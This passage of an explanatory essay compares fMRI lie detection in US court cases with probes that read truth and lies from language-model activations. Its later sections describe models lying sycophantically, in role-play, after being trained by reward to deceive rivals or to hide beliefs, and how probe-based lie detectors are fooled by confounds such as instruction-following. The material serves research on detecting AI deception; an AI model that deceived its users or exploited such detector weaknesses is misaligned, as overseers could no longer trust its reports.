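| What was at stake | Typically about $50 | Prison |
| Second scan after a "deceptive" result | No | Yes |

Laken had seen no effect of age among his volunteers and assumed there would be none in an older man. But he agreed that how well the technology works on a 63-year-old is "unknown". Age could matter even if older people lie in the same way as younger ones, because it affects blood flow independently of neural activity, as the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience points out.

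The delay may be a more serious problem. Laken knew of no research on what he called a "long-term lie". Rehearsed lies may produce less activity in the anterior cingulate, one of the regions his method used, so a defendant who had told the same false story for years might be especially likely to pass.

### Why the judges excluded Semrau's scans

After a two-day hearing in May 2010, Magistrate Judge Tu Pham recommended excluding the evidence, and the district court adopted his report. Pham accepted that researchers had tested the theory in the laboratory and published some peer-reviewed work. But nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory, and there were no established standards for testing real suspects.

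Pham also thought that Laken had broken his own protocol by repeating a scan after a "deceptive" result, and asked whether a fourth scan might have found Semrau deceptive again. Repeating a test helps liars if only the best result counts. If a scan wrongly clears 10% of liars and its errors are independent, a liar has a 19% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 27% chance in three.

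On general acceptance, Pham could quote Laken's own collaborators. Kozel, Mark George and Kevin Johnson had submitted affidavits supporting the scans, but in 2008 they had written that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". They had also warned that different types of lies may produce different brain patterns, so examiners might need different protocols for different uses. If so, success in detecting lies about a mock theft would be weak evidence that the scans could detect lies about billing fraud.

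Pham gave separate reasons for refusing the scans under Rule 403. The defence had arranged them without telling the prosecutors, who could not observe them or suggest questions. Semrau risked nothing by being scanned, since Laken testified that nobody would have released an unfavourable result. His lawyers wanted the results only to support his credibility, and courts in earlier polygraph cases had called that use highly prejudicial when a case depends on whether the jury believes someone. Pham also doubted that an "overall" result could help a jury decide which statements to believe.

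On June 17, 2010, the jury convicted Semrau of three counts of health care fraud and acquitted him of nearly everything else, including all the charges about movement tests (Shen and Jones, 2011, *Brain Scans as Evidence*). It therefore convicted him on the topic on which he had passed the scan at the first attempt, and acquitted him on the one that had produced a "deceptive" result. This doesn't prove that the scans were wrong, since a jury can also be mistaken and an acquittal is not a finding of innocence.

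Semrau appealed, and in September 2012 the Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion on both grounds. The appeal judges asked whether the trial court had abused its discretion, rather than deciding afresh whether the scans were reliable, and they could not consider research published after the trial court's decision. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the ruling "the right decision", at least given what researchers then knew.

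Semrau had argued that Pham invented the distinction between laboratory and real-world accuracy. Stranch replied that Laken and other researchers had drawn that distinction. She also questioned whether anyone could measure accuracy on real lies, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. Researchers could partly solve this problem by scanning suspects whose guilt or innocence later became clear from other evidence, although Kozel and his coauthors thought it would be hard to find enough of them.

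Semrau's best precedent was a case in which the same appeals court had admitted DNA tests soon after *Daubert*, remarking that every useful new development must have its first day in court. Stranch distinguished the two cases because a DNA expert tells jurors something outside their knowledge, whereas a lie detection expert gives them another opinion on whether a witness is truthful, which they already have to decide. She wrote that as lie detection technology improves, its value as proof may come to outweigh the concerns under Rule 403.

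### A witness in Brooklyn and a murder defendant in Maryland

Two weeks before Pham's report, a trial judge in Brooklyn had rejected another Cephos scan for a different reason. Cynette Wilson claimed that a temporary employment agency had stopped giving her work because she had complained of sexual harassment. Her case relied on Ronald Armstrong, the only witness who could say that an agency employee had told him not to place her. She wanted Laken to testify that Armstrong was very probably telling the truth.

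Miller (2010), in *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P*, refused even to hold a hearing on the science. New York's version of the Frye test allows expert testimony only on matters beyond the ordinary juror's understanding, and Miller held that judging a witness's credibility is the jury's job. He quoted an earlier New York decision warning that jurors faced with rival experts on credibility could lose sight of the real issues or let an expert decide for them. He added only at the end that scientists had not accepted fMRI lie detection as reliable. A Scientific American article on the 2010 rulings explains that his main ground applies whether or not the test works.

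In the Maryland case, Gary Smith, an Army veteran, faced a second trial for the fatal 2006 shooting of his roommate, Michael McQueen, after an appeals court threw out his first conviction. Smith said McQueen had killed himself, but he had given detectives three different accounts of the night. ABA Journal's *Murder Defendant Claims MRI Scan Indicates He Didn't Kill; Judge Disallows Evidence* identifies No Lie MRI as the company that scanned him.

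Laris (2012), in *Debate on brain scans as lie detectors highlighted in Maryland murder trial*, reports that technicians told Smith to lie about his military service, for example by denying that he had been deployed in Iraq. They then compared his brain activity during these lies with his activity when he answered questions such as "Did you shoot Mike McQueen?" Frank Haist, the company's consultant, said that Smith's brain activity during the latter answers did not look like lying, although he could not say with certainty that Smith was telling the truth.

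This comparison works only if an instructed lie about Iraq produces a brain pattern similar to that of a self-serving lie about a killing. If it doesn't, a guilty man's denial would also fail to match. In Feng's experiment, published a decade later, classifiers trained on instructed lies did little better than chance on chosen ones, which suggests that the danger is real. Elizabeth Phelps made much the same objection in court, testifying that there was "no evidence" that scans could reveal a "real-world, self-serving lie".

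Both sides cited Ganis's birth-date experiment, in which accuracy was high with cooperative students but collapsed when they used countermeasures. After three days of testimony, Judge Eric Johnson said of the experts, "These are brilliant people, and they don't agree." In his written ruling, which the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience quotes, he refused the scans because scientists did not generally accept the method. The prosecutor had also argued that the jury should decide credibility, but Johnson, unlike Miller, heard the scientific evidence in detail.

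Smith's lawyer tried again before a later trial, but the court denied him a new hearing on the technology, according to Vice's *Lie Detector Brain Scans Could Be the Future of Murder Trials*. Smith eventually took an Alford plea, in which a defendant maintains his innocence but accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict him. PBS's *Could brain scans determine guilt or innocence in court* reports that the chief executive of the scanning company, which it names as Truthful Brain Corporation, hoped to get the technology admitted in another case.

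At least one court may have heard fMRI lie detection evidence. Laken testified in the Semrau case that such evidence had been presented in a post-conviction case in South Carolina. Stranch noted that it was unclear how the court had used the evidence, and that there was no sign anyone had challenged it. In April 2026, Rakoff wrote that scientists' critiques had led courts to exclude the scans in some of the pioneering cases, and mentioned no court that had admitted them.

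### Would a perfect detector get in?

The judges' reasons fall into quite different groups once we ask whether better science could answer them:

| Reason for exclusion | Where it mattered | Would it exclude an accurate detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown accuracy on real lies | Semrau | No |
| The test differed from the studies | Semrau | No |
| No general acceptance by scientists | Smith and Semrau, briefly Wilson | Not once scientists accepted it |
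| No verdict on specific answers | Semrau | Only if it could not judge single answers |
| A test arranged without the other side | Semrau | Possibly, but both sides could take part |
| Credibility is for the jury | Wilson, with related concerns in Semrau | Yes |

The top two reasons are about generalisation. They match the experiments, in which methods that worked in one task did much worse in another. The side offering the evidence had to show that it was reliable, so the judges could exclude it because of uncertainty alone, without finding that lying lacks a shared brain signature. Johnson's ruling is even weaker evidence about the brain, because general acceptance depends on what scientists think of a method at a particular time.

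Miller's main ground, the jury's role, provides no evidence about the brain, because it would have kept out Armstrong's scan even if researchers had found a signature that appeared in every lie and nowhere else. *Liar, Liar, Jury's the Trier?* (Meixner, 2012) lists the jury's role as one of two primary reasons courts have hesitated to admit credibility tests based on neuroscience.

A general rule that only jurors may judge credibility is harder to defend if a detector is very accurate. Jurors' deference to the detector is most worrying when it is often wrong. If it were right 99% of the time on real lies, deferring to it would usually lead them to the truth. People could still object that a trial should leave such judgements to fellow citizens, but brain research can't settle how trials should work.

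### Schauer's case for weak evidence

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 2010 that courts should have compared the scans with how jurors decide who is lying without them. Jurors often rely on a witness's demeanour, and Rakoff notes that a great many studies have found such judgements inconsistent and highly unreliable. Schauer argued that flawed science may be no worse than "the nonscience that lurks in the heads of judges and jurors". Haist made a similar case for Smith's scan, saying that it was "just another way he acts", like the sweating or nervousness jurors would watch for.

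Rakoff illustrates the argument with a plumber who testifies that pipes burst for only three reasons, and that he has ruled out two of them. No one has tested his theory or measured its error rate, yet Rakoff thinks most judges would let the jury hear it. Schauer wanted courts to treat experimental science similarly, using cross-examination and opposing experts to expose its weaknesses.

Schauer also argued that the accuracy required should depend on how a court uses the evidence. *Lie-Detection, Neuroscience, and the Law of Evidence* argues more generally that admissibility can't be a purely scientific question. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Schauer*, he considered 60% a conservative estimate of fMRI's accuracy. He thought this was too low to convict someone by itself, but enough to raise a reasonable doubt about guilt.

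How much a favourable scan should count depends on the other evidence. Suppose 95 of every 100 defendants facing similar evidence are guilty. A test that is right 60% of the time, for liars and honest people alike, would clear 38 of the guilty and 3 of the innocent, so about 93% of the people it cleared would still be guilty. A favourable scan should therefore barely affect a strong case against a defendant, though it could change the outcome of a close one.

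Sixty per cent may also be optimistic for a new kind of lie. Kozel's sabotage test and Feng's best classifier were both right only 58% of the time, and neither experiment involved a real crime. In the collection edited by Bizzi and colleagues, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that scientists should measure error rates and how they vary with circumstances, and that legal experts should decide what rate is acceptable. This supports Schauer's claim that the threshold is a legal question. But judges can't apply even a lenient threshold to Semrau's scan without knowing roughly how often such a scan would clear a guilty 63-year-old denying a fraud from years earlier.

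Another reply is that weak evidence can make jurors less accurate if they trust it too much. Stranch thought that jurors without scientific training would struggle to resolve the disputes over Laken's method. Jurors may find it easier to discount their impression that a witness seemed nervous than a scientist's claim of 100% accuracy. They can also watch a witness respond to hostile questions, whereas Semrau had practised his answers to questions that his own lawyer helped to write.

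Rakoff sympathizes with Schauer's approach but doubts that courts should adopt it in every case. He thinks courts using it would have rightly admitted a new method that scientists developed in secret to trace the anthrax in letters mailed after the September 11 attacks. However, Schauer's approach implied overruling *Daubert*, which in Rakoff's view has kept a lot of junk science away from juries. The anthrax method is also easier to defend than lie detection, because investigators can test a spore-tracing method on samples of known origin.

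## The same transfer test applied to language models

Researchers have also run transfer tests on language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word. They train a classifier to tell truths from falsehoods using the numbers a model computes as it processes text, then test the classifier on a new kind of statement or lie. These measurements are exact and one model can supply thousands of them, which avoids some of the problems of brain scanning, but the classifiers often fail in ways that resemble the failures of those trained on brain scans.

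### How a probe reads a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each token's list using information from that token and the ones before it. The numbers at a given layer are called that layer's activations. In the statement "The earth is round", only the list for "round" can contain information from the whole sentence, so researchers often use the activations for the last token.

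Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual way to train a probe. Researchers give the model statements they already know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They record the model's activations at one layer for each statement, then fit a classifier, the probe, to separate the true statements from the false ones. The probe takes only the activations as input and is often a weighted sum, like the linear classifiers used on brain scans. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats probes and the "decoding models" that neuroscientists fit to brain activity as the same kind of tool.

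Both fields also face the question of what a successful classifier has found. As *Decoding Probing* (2024) explains, neuroscientists often assume that if they can consistently decode a property from brain activity, the activity represents that property. Levinstein and Herrmann give an example in which this assumption would fail. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about which way stock prices will move. You can forecast prices accurately by reversing his advice, but your forecasts won't show what he believes. Likewise, a probe might extract accurate answers from a model's activations by combining them in a way the model never does.

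### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested whether probes could handle a small change in wording. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on several topics and tested them on another. Using LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, they got accuracies of 69% to 97% on left-out topics, with the highest scores on two that overlapped, cities and capitals. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the results for the model's last layer:

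| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated statements, with no negated statements in training | 40.8% | 55.5% |
| Negated statements, with negated statements from the other topic in training | 52.6% | 56.7% |

In the bottom row, the probes had trained on the ordinary versions of the test statements and on hundreds of negated statements about the other topic, but they did little better than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have given each negated fact the same label as the original and scored about 17%. The 40.8% may instead reflect a mixture of cues that happened to go with truth in the original sentences.

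Levinstein and Herrmann think this problem is especially hard to avoid when the target is truth. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose labels nobody disputes. Among such statements, the true ones are almost always also commonly believed, easy to check online or similar in style to Wikipedia. Adding negated sentences to the training data rules out one of the properties the probe could be detecting instead of truth, but leaves the others.

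Failures with negation may also depend on which layer researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without negation, and they classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onward. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes got negated statements almost entirely backwards, with an AUC near 0. In the middle layers, they handled both kinds well. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others, though this doesn't explain the 2023 failure, which came from late layers of another model.

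### Why a belief should look the same across domains

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four requirements that a representation found by a probe should meet before we call it a belief. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing or negating a sentence has the right effect. The model should use it in producing its output. Finally, it should be uniform, encoding truth the same way across subjects so that one decoding rule works for all of them. A representation that encoded truth for both cities and numbers, but with opposite signs, would not be uniform.

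They require uniformity mainly for a practical reason. We want to read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers we don't know, such as whether a job candidate will perform well. We have no labelled examples of those, so we can only train a probe on settled questions and hope that the same rule applies. They also argue that without uniformity, a model might still track the truth piecemeal but would have no single representation to call its belief. Such a representation would be close to the shared signature that researchers have looked for in the brain.

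A made-up model with two activations shows how uniformity can fail:

| Statement | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | 2 | 0 |
| False, about a city | 0 | 0 |
| True, about a plant | 0 | 2 |
| False, about a plant | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained on cities would give activation 1 a weight of 1 and activation 2 a weight of 0. With a threshold of 1, it would classify every statement about cities correctly. But it would give every statement about plants a score of 0, so its AUC on plants would be 50%, even though the model separates true and false statements about plants just as clearly.

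Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree, and as relative to the methods available. If the representation of truth moved predictably between layers as sentences became more complex, a decoder that followed it could still be uniform. They thought the evidence in 2024 counted weakly against a strong form of uniformity in simple probes. Later experiments have tested uniformity on many more kinds of truth.

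### Seven tasks and little transfer

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) tested three models on questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. It trained probes to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. The wrong answers were mistakes rather than lies, so the probes may have been measuring something like confidence.

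Probes transferred fairly well among three datasets that tested recall of general facts. Performance dropped sharply for most other combinations, with little transfer between the biology and mathematics datasets and the rest. A probe trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh also did clearly worse than one trained on the seventh, and more complicated probes didn't help.

To explain the failures, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and pairs with higher scores tended to transfer better. They concluded that models have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

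This conclusion may rely too heavily on the weights. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so two probes can differ mainly in weights that have almost no effect on their scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this and explained 98% of the variation in transfer between probes, up from 56% without the correction. The close fit is less surprising because the corrected measure is mathematically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Still, it means that probes with nearly perpendicular weights can detect the same thing. In Lee's brain classifiers, by contrast, nearly identical weight maps gave different results.

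### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues found much better transfer. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model, and built sets of true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
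- ethical (whether an action, such as telling a jury the truth, is wrong)

Probes trained on any one type had an AUC above 95% on that type and also worked well on the other four. This transfer is impressive, but the first four types had a lot in common. In each, the claim appeared as the model's reply to the same request for a fact, and another AI had written the false claims by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not". If "not" was more common in the false claims of every type, it could have helped the probes transfer. The team varied the alterations to make such shortcuts less useful, and the fifth type, ethical statements, had a different format.

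The same probes performed close to chance, with an AUC of about 55%, on two kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer and compared them with cases in which the user favoured the answer the model had already given.

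Some of these switches may not have been lies. A person may sincerely change their mind after hearing that a physics professor disagrees with them, and the model switched less often when it was initially more confident. If some switches were real changes of belief, a probe for belief would be right not to flag them.

For the other kind, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted a true statement as the lie, because the user was expecting falsehoods. A probe that tracked literal truth should label these cases backwards, and one that tracked whether the model was meeting expectations should label them correctly. A score near 50% fits neither prediction well. The researchers also trained a probe on these inverted cases and tested it on the five ordinary types of truth, where its AUC was about 28%. Scoring that far below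 chance suggests the probe had learned something about literal truth, but with the labels reversed.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one, about as well as the best specialised probes. This suggests that sycophantic lies do have something in common with ordinary falsehoods, despite the failures to transfer. They conclude that a probe can fail to transfer because training on one domain didn't find the general direction, even though one exists. They think models contain some directions that track truth in every domain tested, some that work in several, and some that work in only one.

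### Is a direction that works everywhere a shared signal?

A probe's success after joint training doesn't prove that a model encodes truth the same way across domains. In the model with two activations, a probe trained on cities and plants together could give both activations a weight of 1. Every true statement would then score 2 and every false one 0, so a single direction would separate true from false perfectly in both domains, even though the model encodes truth separately in each. If the model used a third activation for statements about the weather, the probe would fail on them.

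The stronger test is therefore to leave a domain out of training. When Azizian and colleagues did this, their probes got worse. They also found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of seven separate probes, as we'd expect if joint training mostly collected separate signals. Ying's results on five types of truth are better evidence of a shared signal, because the probes transferred to types they hadn't been trained on. The joint probe's success on sycophantic lies is more ambiguous, since its training data included them.

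To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along one direction at a time and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to factual questions. Most directions that worked in only one domain slightly strengthened this preference, while the general direction slightly weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. The test may also have put the general direction at a disadvantage, because that direction included information about sycophancy that was irrelevant to factual questions.

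A model's training can also change how much different kinds of lie have in common. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUC of 74% on sycophantic lies before Llama 70B was trained as a chat assistant, and 62% afterwards. Two models from another family, Qwen, showed the same change only with different probe settings.

### Probes that learned the instructions instead

Other recent experiments identify what a probe has learned instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says when acting as an ordinary assistant. An actor speaking a false line isn't lying, but the researchers chose this broad definition because users could be misled either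 way.

At first, each true answer followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant and each false one followed an instruction to play a character. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the instruction. To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers after the same character instruction. They also built a "compliance" test in which the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's reply was either "(13)" or "[11]". These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

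| What the probe trained on | Different instructions | Same instruction | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 86.2% | 43.8% | 17.0% |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 90.1% | 32.8% | 14.1% |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 90.6% | 90.1% | 3.2% |
| Simple true and false statements | 89.9% | 88.5% | 10.5% |
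| Simple statements plus answers that the model was told to get wrong | 98.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The top two probes were trained on data in which the instruction revealed the label, and their performance fell below chance when both answers had the same instruction. The performance of the next two changed much less. But all four failed the compliance test, where they mostly scored the wrong answer as more truthful because it followed the rule.

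The bottom row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data included questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly, so obeying meant giving a false answer. Its perfect score on the compliance test mainly shows that this training worked. The 97.6% is better evidence, since the probe hadn't trained on any of the characters. Some confounds probably remain undiscovered. On the newer Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but its AUC was only 17% when both answers followed the same character instruction.

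Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated the same problem in a simple game. The model is told a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally cases can't distinguish them.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an average AUC of 0.6% for the true value on conversations with rivals. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe had an AUC of 99.4% for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could read the true value perfectly, so the low AUC doesn't mean the model had lost track of the truth.

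That second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have contributed to its success. It might also have been detecting a stored copy of the secret value, since the prompt stated it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was still perfect in the later layers in that version, although the model lied less reliably.

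### Perfect transfer with one template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) shows how a shared format can make transfer look better than it is. Nyoma trained probes to separate a small Qwen model's honest answers from its lies, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUC of 100% on the other two.

Every lie in this test followed the same kind of prompt, which began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The probe may therefore have detected the fiction game rather than the lie. Nyoma points this out and suggests training on one way of prompting lies and testing on another. Another experiment in *Rift* changed both the model and the way of prompting the lie, and still gave an average AUC of 82%. This suggests that the wording of one template does not fully explain the results, but the probe may still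 have been detecting a request to say something false rather than lying itself.

Lies seem to be harder to detect when the model wasn't prompted to tell them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on prompted lies in 31 models and found that they generally worked better on more capable models. It then tested the detectors on 13 models that had learned in training to hide what they believed. Both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on the probabilities a model gives to its words. Only the detector that read the model's written reasoning remained strong, averaging 82% across lies and truths, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

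### Where the human comparison holds

Several of these failures have close counterparts in the brain-scan experiments:

| Problem | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth goes with something else in the training data | Admitting a card always meant pressing a rare "yes" | A true answer to an ally was always the prescribed one |
| The new test keeps the old format | New students played the same card game | New subjects came with the same fiction game |
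| The new lies come about differently | Classifiers trained on instructed lies reached at most 58% on chosen lies | Probes did much worse on trained-in lies than on prompted ones |
| The classifier responds to something besides the target | A lie classifier also picked out selfish but honest choices | Several probes rated compliant falsehoods as true |

Researchers in both fields have to find cases in which truth does not coincide with the suspected confound, such as the salience of a playing card or obedience to instructions.

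Researchers in both fields also have to decide what counts as deception. People in the strategic games sometimes misled a partner with a true message. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some language models can also deceive reliably without saying anything false. A probe for false statements is not designed to detect this kind of deception, however well it transfers.

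### Where it breaks down

The biggest difference from fMRI is that a probe can read every activation in a language model separately and without the delay of the blood-oxygen response. An fMRI voxel averages over many neurons, so if half of them became more active during a lie and the other half became less active, the average might not change at all. *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) notes that no one knows the full power of linear decoding from fMRI, so a failure to decode something may reflect the limits of the imaging. When a probe fails on a language model, researchers can largely rule out noisy measurements and look for other explanations.

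Language model studies also have far more data. Feng's experiment on chosen lies used 21 people, while Ying and colleagues had about 1,200 statements for most types of truth. Larger datasets make overfitting less likely and weak signals easier to find, but they don't remove a confound present throughout the data.

Most probe experiments train and test on a single model, so the fairest human comparison is a classifier trained on one task and tested on another in the same person. This avoids differences in brain shape and organisation between individuals. Feng's best result of this kind was 56%, so those differences can't be the only reason for poor transfer in people.

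In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on four language models and varied how many layers the detectors could use. Access to one layer of activations helped a lot, but access to more layers didn't always improve results on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. Extra layers may contain more signals of truth, but also more confounds for a detector to learn.

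Researchers can also change a model's activations and see how its answers change. In Jayabahu's game, pushing the activations in the direction that revealed the true value almost never made Gemma-2-9B tell the truth to rivals, with at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. At the strengths tested, the direction was therefore a poor way to control what the model said, even though it was excellent for reading the true value. The closest human evidence comes from people with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, who are less averse to lying. Such damage is much less precise than changing one direction, and it can't be undone to rerun the same trial.

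People are easier to study in one respect, because we can be confident that a student knows which cards are in his pocket. It is much less clear what a language model believes, or whether it has beliefs at all. Economists can encourage people to reveal their beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Researchers have to infer the model's belief from its other answers or its written reasoning, so when a probe disagrees with the label, either one may be wrong.

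### What each field can infer from the other

The language-model results show that a single direction can work on all the tasks even when transfer between pairs of them is poor. The same could be true of the brain, so a classifier's failure to transfer from card lies to theft lies doesn't prove that the two have nothing in common. But the results give little reason to expect such a direction in the brain. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with twigs arranged quite differently inside. People and models can likewise produce similar sentences without sharing much internal structure.

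They do suggest a better experiment. Researchers could scan the same people while they lied about cards, a theft and money, train one classifier on all three, and test it on a fourth kind of lie. If they tested it only on the three kinds used in training, it might do well by blending separate signals, as in the example of cities and plants.

The human failures also don't show whether language models represent truth in a uniform way. A brain classifier might fail because of noise or a small sample, and neither would limit a probe in the same way. The methods of the human experiments are more useful here than their results. Lee's control game separated lying from selfishness, and the compliance test serves a similar purpose for probes. Jayabahu recommends testing one fixed probe across conditions, as Wager's group did with its pain pattern, because retraining the probe for each condition can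 make the model seem to have changed when only the probe has. In one set of tests on a Llama model, the retrained and fixed probes were both perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, the retrained probe had an AUC of 8% and the fixed probe 99%.
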